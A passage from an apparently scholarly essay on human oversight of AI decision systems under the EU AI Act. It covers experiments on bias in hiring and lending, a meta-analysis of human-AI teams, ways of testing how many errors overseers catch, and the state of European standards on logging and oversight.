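In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test human oversight of AI-supported decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the study.

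The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes. They also received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among their inputs, and the "fair" models left both out.

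Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The human resources professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if the person they lent to had paid back more. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 had recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups with a model also saw an explanation, made with the LIME method, that graded each characteristic with plus or minus signs. For example, the generic model's explanation might show "Male + +" for one applicant and "Female − −" for the other.

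The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair model than a generic one. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the professionals still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With a generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians.

They did not follow the models closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but as a group they earned no more than the professionals who decided alone. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Still, the models influenced them enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

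These professionals could choose whichever applicant they liked, so they had causal power. They had also read the warning and could see the grades for gender. But many of them may have lacked fitting intentions. The experiment paid them for picking productive applicants, not for being fair, and in interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict for a manager who has to both invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. On this evidence, better explications alone would not be enough either.

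The experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped, because everyone who had a model saw them. Testing this would have required another group that received recommendations without grades. The experiment also measured overall bias in the choices without classifying individual recommendations as right or wrong, so nobody can calculate d′ from its results.

The professionals interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also said they lacked feedback on how their choices had turned out. Without it, an overseer cannot tell whether her threshold for overriding is too high or too low.

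### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and both together. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision. The meta-analysis reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

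| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

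AI helped people on average, but either the person or the AI alone would usually have done better than the two together. The benefit of working together depends heavily on which of them is better alone. In one set of experiments on recognising fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people who classified pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

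The recruiter in the example resembles the people with the hotel reviews. The system alone is right about 95 per cent of its proposed rejections, but after she reviews them without explanations, 88.5 per cent of the decisions are right. This will be common, because companies tend to buy systems that do a task better than their staff.

Explanations made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, and neither did showing how confident the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on both. That goes further than the result allows, for several reasons:

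- The analysis compares experiments that included explanations with others that did not, and these also differed in their tasks and participants.
- It counts only whether there was an explanation, so a misleading bar chart and a proved set of decisive inputs would fall into the same category.
- Many of the experiments measured overall accuracy, which mixes errors caught with correct decisions overturned.
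- Explanations may help with some kinds of AI and hurt with others. Vaccaro and colleagues expect such interactions but had too few experiments to detect them.

Other results favour oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified a system's errors, and one in which practising on faulty outputs helped people find such errors later. Other researchers made people think about a case before settling on an answer, which made them less likely to simply adopt the system's view, although they also liked the system less. A system can also propose a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For some tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from that set. In the game with the search robot, too, participants mostly noticed when an explanation failed to show that a plan was optimal.

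In most of these cases, the person either knew something she could compare with the system's output or had a limited task that suited her. The line from the CV would help the recruiter for the same reason. A score with a list of weights gives her nothing to compare the score with.

Vaccaro and colleagues also defend keeping people in the process where rare errors do great harm, as in radiology or bail decisions, provided that people reduce such errors. An average over all cases cannot show whether they do. The team found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.

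### Checklists and experiments

A provider or deployer has to show an authority that its overseers can do their job. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing this but has no data of its own.

One way to test oversight is with a checklist. An auditor might ask whether anyone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a company can pass every item while its overseers miss most errors. The professionals with the generic model would have passed the first item, since the researchers had warned them about trusting AI too much. The list could also grow indefinitely, because Article 14 does not specify how long a shift may last or what skills the overseer needs.

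The other way to test oversight is an experiment. Overseers work with the system for a set time while testers record which errors they notice and whether they overturn the right decisions. Testers can also compare two designs, such as two kinds of explanation. An experiment provides evidence of what overseers actually do, but it requires staff who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another setting. For example, a hospital learns little about its radiologists from a test with recruiters. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since every software update or new colleague could change the result.

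Langer and colleagues propose combining checklists with experiments, for example by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. Choosing the method by condition may be more useful. An auditor can check causal power in an afternoon by overturning ten proposals and seeing whether all ten applicants receive an invitation. For epistemic access, the company needs to measure how many errors the recruiter catches, because a certificate for attending a training course proves very little. To test self-control, the company could compare her results from the first and last hours of a shift.

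Experiments also require testers to know which decisions are wrong. This is easy when a system misreads a date, but much harder when the issue is fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. One tester may count a deduction for parental leave as an error, while another may accept it as company policy. Tests will therefore tend to cover errors that are easy to define, which may not be the ones that harm applicants most.

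Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could pass as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that it had chosen the best one possible. Small companies without a compliance department would also be unsure what the law requires of them.

### How many cases a test needs

Only wrong decisions can show whether an overseer catches errors, so the size of a test depends on how many it contains. Suppose the recruiter catches about 60 per cent of errors and the company wants to know this figure to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula gives:

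1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 93 wrong decisions

A comparison needs more. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that one design leads to a catch rate of 70 per cent and another to 60, testers need about 354 wrong decisions for each design. The rarer the errors, the more cases someone has to review to come across that many:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases to measure one catch rate | Time at a minute per case | Cases per design to compare two |
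|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,860 | 31 hours | 7,080 |
| 1% | 9,300 | 155 hours | 35,400 |
| 0.1% | 93,000 | 1,550 hours | 354,000 |

At an error rate of one in a thousand, measuring a single catch rate would take one person most of a working year. Comparing sensitivity can be even harder. In the earlier example, d′ fell from 1.53 to 1.37, but with 50 errors in each condition, chance could easily produce such a difference. Testers would need about 20,000 proposals per condition, 1,000 of them wrong, to detect it reliably.

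A company may want to show that the overseer misses hardly any dangerous errors. For it to claim with 95 per cent confidence that she catches at least 95 per cent of them, she has to catch 59 out of 59. If she misses one, the company has to extend the test.

These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that every case is independent. If several recruiters share the work, one may catch 80 per cent of errors and another 40 per cent. The average then describes neither recruiter, and the company needs more cases, and preferably more recruiters, to estimate that average as precisely.

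Testers can save time by planting errors. If half the cases are wrong, 186 cases are enough to measure one catch rate, and the test takes about three hours. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people are especially prone to automation bias when a system hardly ever fails. A recruiter who finds an error in every second case will be far more alert than she is at work, so the test will probably overstate her usual catch rate.

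A slower method avoids much of this. The company could mix two made-up applications with known errors into the recruiter's normal work each day. After 47 working days, she would have seen all 93 errors at nearly the usual rate. The company would have to tell her about this in advance and make sure that no planted application takes a real applicant's place. It should also plant some correct rejections that look suspicious, to measure how often she overturns decisions that were right.

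### Where the European standards stand

The details of such tests could come from *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. They are voluntary, but if a provider follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the provider's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission has requested standards on subjects including logging, transparency and human oversight. In May 2026, it expected the first ones to appear that year, after which it still has to review them.

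The draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on which events to log for each of the purposes in Article 12, and requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log. Its specific provisions on input data and on the people who review results cover only remote biometric identification, as in Article 12, so the logistics company may still have to work out for itself whether to log the recruiter's decision.

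The European draft refers to an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, on which national bodies voted between November 2025 and February 2026. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), human oversight is one of three kinds of trigger for a log entry, alongside normal operation and automated monitoring. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. A catalogue entry from roughly the first months of the vote listed June 2027 as the publication date of the European version, about half a year before the duties for hiring systems apply.

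A log of interventions would help with testing but cannot replace it. In the example without explanations, the log would show that the recruiter overturned 125 of 1,000 proposals. Someone who overturned 125 at random would leave the same total but catch only about six of the 50 errors. To tell the difference, the company has to find out later which decisions were right, or plant cases for which it already knows the answer.

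Another part of the European series, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight and transparency. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, records that on 11 March 2026 Serbia approved a project to adopt prEN 18229-3. This is a step in Serbia's national procedure and does not mean that the European text is finished.

Like the draft on logging, this part is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The provider can build the override button and supply the explication, but the recruiter's employer decides how many applications she reviews in a day and what her bonus depends on. The provider's test results also come from its own test subjects rather than the employer's recruiters. A useful standard would have providers report how many errors their test subjects caught, how many correct decisions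 they overturned and how often errors occurred in the test, so that the employer could repeat the test with its own recruiters and compare the results.
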